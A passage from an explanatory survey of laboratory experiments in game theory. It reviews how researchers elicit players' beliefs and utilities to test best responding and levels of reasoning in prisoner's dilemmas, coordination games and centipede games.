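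In a constant-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so nobody can raise the total by being generous. That seems to help a little, but results were also much better in Rey-Biel's variable-sum games than in those of Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker. The particular payoffs, the subjects or the procedures must explain the rest of the difference.

Wolff and Folli's own explanation is that many people have a spread of possible probabilities in mind, rather than a single one, and draw a new one each time they need it. Suppose Player 1 thinks R is 20 percent likely half the time and 40 percent likely the other half, with L as the only alternative. T is her best choice at 20 percent and B at 40 percent. If she draws once to choose and again to answer the question, her choice contradicts her answer half the time, even though she responded correctly to each draw.

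To vary how uncertain people were, Wolff and Folli had 55 participants pick one of four labelled boxes in each of 24 rounds. A participant won €7 if her box differed from the one a randomly drawn person had picked in an earlier experiment. Before choosing, she saw between 0 and 360 of the earlier choices. The best-response rate stayed around 68 percent however many choices participants saw. The model can explain this, because evidence that supports a person's first guess makes her more certain, while evidence against it makes her less certain until there is a lot of it. In a follow-up, Wolff and Folli asked participants for the same probabilities again after seven seconds, and they often gave different ones.

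If this is right, a low best-response rate is weaker evidence against rationality than it looks, because the definition of a rational player assumes that she has one belief to respond to.

### Measuring utilities as well

A choice that doesn't fit a player's stated beliefs may still be rational if her utilities differ from the money payoffs. Healy (2024, *Epistemic Experiments*) therefore elicited utilities too. For instance, he asked subjects what chance of $20 for both players would be as good to them as $5 for themselves and $10 for the other player. Each subject also stated how likely the other player was to choose each action, guessed what the other had stated, and gave the probability that the other's choice was a best response to the other player's own answers. Healy paid for one randomly chosen decision, so subjects couldn't use one answer to hedge against another.

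In the main experiment, 150 students at Ohio State University played five games with two actions each. One of them was dominance-solvable, with these payoffs in dollars:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 10, 5 | 15, 15 |
| **D** | 5, 10 | 1, 1 |

Every Player 1 chose U, but 18 of the 73 Player 2s with complete answers chose L. If Player 2 cares only about his own money and is risk-neutral, L is a best response only if he gives D a probability above 10/19, or 53 percent. All 67 Player 2s with selfish utilities stated beliefs that made R the better choice, and 14 of them chose L anyway. These 14 failed to act on their own beliefs, but an experimenter with only the choices would conclude that they doubted Player 1's rationality. Healy suspects that they wanted to avoid any chance of the $1 outcome more strongly than their own valuation of it would justify.

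In the prisoner's dilemma, 45 of 144 subjects cooperated. Judged by the money payoffs alone, none of them was rational, because cooperating is a dominated action. But 24 were rational given their elicited utilities and beliefs, mostly because they preferred mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. Eighteen of the other 21 had reported utilities that made defecting better whatever the other player did, so no belief could justify cooperating.

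Those 18 may have valued the act of cooperating itself. Healy's method can't detect this, because it measures how much people like outcomes and assumes that they don't care how the outcomes came about. But they might care. For example, a player who could have won $100 by taking a chance but ends up with $5 may feel worse if she never took the chance than if she took it and the other player let her down. Healy doubts that anyone can elicit utilities that include such feelings, since an experimenter can't pay a subject for an action she didn't take.

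Given their utilities, 78 percent of all Player 2s in the dominance-solvable game, 76 percent of subjects in the prisoner's dilemma and 62 percent in a coordination game where the players prefer different equilibria best responded to their stated beliefs. In the coordination game, 53 selfish Player 2s should have played for Player 1's preferred equilibrium, but 27 of them played for their own, although the median member of the group was 90 percent sure that Player 1 wouldn't do the same. When Player 2 could see Player 1's move before choosing, more than 90 percent of Player 2s in each game best responded. Uncertainty about the other player therefore seems to cause many of the failures to best respond, as Wolff and Folli's model implies, but the model doesn't easily explain why some people who were certain that Player 1 would choose U still chose L.

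Healy found no correlation between a subject's failures to best respond in one game and in another. So people don't seem to divide into rational and irrational types, just as they didn't divide neatly by order of rationality across games.

### Passing because others are generous

Healy also ran six-move centipede games, which help to explain the early passes described in the previous section. In one version, Ann gets $12 and Bob $9 if she takes at move 1. If she passes and Bob takes, she gets $11 and he gets $15, so passing costs her at most a dollar and gives Bob six more. Healy compared players' utilities over each stretch of three moves and found that in 44 percent of cases the player moving preferred to pass whatever the opponent did next. More than half of the other players believed their opponent was more likely to pass than the share of these generous players alone would imply. In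 the last round, nobody took in the first three moves.

In a winner-take-all version, where the player who takes gets nearly everything, players showed this generosity in only 9 percent of cases, and 68 percent of games in the last round ended at move 1. To explain their data, McKelvey and Palfrey had assumed that some players were altruists. Healy measured the altruism and found it much rarer when generosity cost more. His results support their view that an early pass need not reflect doubt about the opponent's rationality.

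Healy also hoped to test strong belief in rationality. The test requires a Bob who is confident that Ann is rational and will take, and who then sees her pass. In the cheap version, no Bob started with both beliefs. In the winner-take-all version, so few Anns passed that Healy had only a handful of cases, and in those Bob's confidence in Ann's rationality didn't fall.

In *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, Wang (2015) questioned second movers more directly about strong belief. In the experiment, 120 students at the University of Pittsburgh played a three-move game 15 times, with a new partner each time.

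| How the game ends | Ann's points | Bob's points |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at move 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Bob takes at move 2 | 10 | 40 |
| Ann takes at move 3 | 40 | 30 |
| Ann passes at move 3 | 25 | 45 |

Ann submitted a plan and predicted whether Bob would take or pass. Bob then divided 100 percent among six combinations of her plan and prediction, and did so again if she passed at move 1. Asking about combinations matters because Bob can judge whether Ann is rational only by considering her plan and prediction together. Healy asked about them separately, so he needed an extra question about rationality.

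Players in both roles sometimes failed to best respond, though Wang reports best-response rates not significantly below 80 percent. Both groups best responded more often in a second version, where every ending paid 50 points in total. After seeing Ann pass, few Bobs in either version were certain both that she was rational and that she believed he was rational. Wang explains the difference between the versions by supposing that some players care about the total payoff, much like Healy's generous players.

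Wang's measure probably undercounts rational Anns. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Bob will pass. Passing and then taking earns her 22 points on average, against 20 for taking at once, so she should pass. But her best prediction is that Bob will take, and Wang counts that combination as irrational. The same happens to any Ann who passes because she thinks the probability that Bob will pass is between one third and one half. Ann earned points for both her choice and her prediction in the same round, so she could also slightly insure a risky pass by predicting that Bob would take, though a correct prediction earned only 5 points.

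With more than two players, beliefs can conflict in another way. Ann may expect Carol to do one thing while thinking that Bob expects Carol to do something else. *Higher-order beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Calford and Chakraborty, 2022) compared play in such a game with play in successively pruned versions. According to Healy's summary, these mismatches often explained why subjects departed from backward induction. Belief in rationality doesn't rule them out when more than one action could be rational for Carol.

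### The same strategy from different beliefs

In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) use stated beliefs to assign levels of reasoning. Their 394 students at Purdue University played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a 75 percent chance of continuing after every round. For each game, a student chose one of ten complete strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move. In the first and last games, the students also stated how likely they thought each of the ten strategies was.

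A level-1 player thinks all ten strategies are equally likely, and a level-2 player expects only strategies that would suit a level-1 player. When the reward for mutual cooperation is low, always defecting is the best response to both beliefs, so the choice alone can't distinguish the levels. One student who always defected was certain that others would too, and Gill and Rosokha classified that student as level 2. Another student also always defected but assigned a 50% probability to a strategy that punishes each defection twice, and that belief fits neither level.

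| Classification | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Fits both | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Fits neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Among the students who fitted exactly one level, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2.

These shares depend on how much error the classification tolerates. Gill and Rosokha chose the tolerance that put the most students in exactly one level, so the table can't show whether the level-k model is right. A student can also be classified as level 1 by accident. Someone who has no idea what others will do, or doesn't want to think about it, may well write 10 percent next to each strategy. The largest group of students in the first game gave answers close to that.

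### When the question changes the play

Friedenberg and Kneeland avoided asking subjects about their beliefs because they feared that the question would prompt extra reasoning. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found a gap between stated beliefs and choices that fits this worry, and they suggest that subjects pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when they state a belief than when they choose. If so, an experimenter who measured orders of rationality from stated beliefs would overestimate the reasoning behind subjects' choices.

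It is easier to check whether the questions also change how people play. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found mostly insignificant effects on later choices. Healy had new subjects play his games without questions, and found no significant difference in the centipede games or the prisoner's dilemma. In the coordination game, 93 percent of Player 1s chose the action leading to their favourite equilibrium when he asked questions, compared with 63 percent when he didn't.

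The dominance-solvable game is a harder case. There, 25 percent of Player 2s chose L when they were asked questions, compared with 2 of 30 when they were not. The p-value is 0.03, but Healy treats the difference as insignificant because he made ten such comparisons. Yet this is the game where stated beliefs seemed most informative. He argues that questions should make people more careful, and that his failure rates are therefore minimums for ordinary experiments. In this game and the coordination game, the questions seem to have had the opposite effect, perhaps because valuing each outcome separately drew attention to the $1 payoff.

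Subjects may also invent a belief to justify a choice they have already made. This would make them look more rational than they are, so it can't explain the low best-response rates, but it could inflate the higher ones. Healy found a related problem with the utilities subjects reported in a sequential prisoner's dilemma. Second movers reported more selfish utilities after the first mover had defected, so many of them probably waited to see the move before answering. People also tend to think that others resemble them. In the centipede games, selfish players guessed 78 percent of the time that their opponent was selfish, and altruistic players guessed 67 percent of the time that theirs was altruistic.

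Whether players choose a strategy or state their beliefs first, the first answer can affect the second. In the first game, Gill and Rosokha asked for beliefs without warning after students had picked a strategy. This kept the question from affecting the choice, but students could have stated beliefs that justified what they had picked. Healy let subjects answer in any order. He could test whether his questions changed the choices by leaving the questions out, but he saw no good way to test whether choosing had changed the answers. Asking people for their beliefs about a game between two others might not solve this, because spectators may think about the game quite differently from players.
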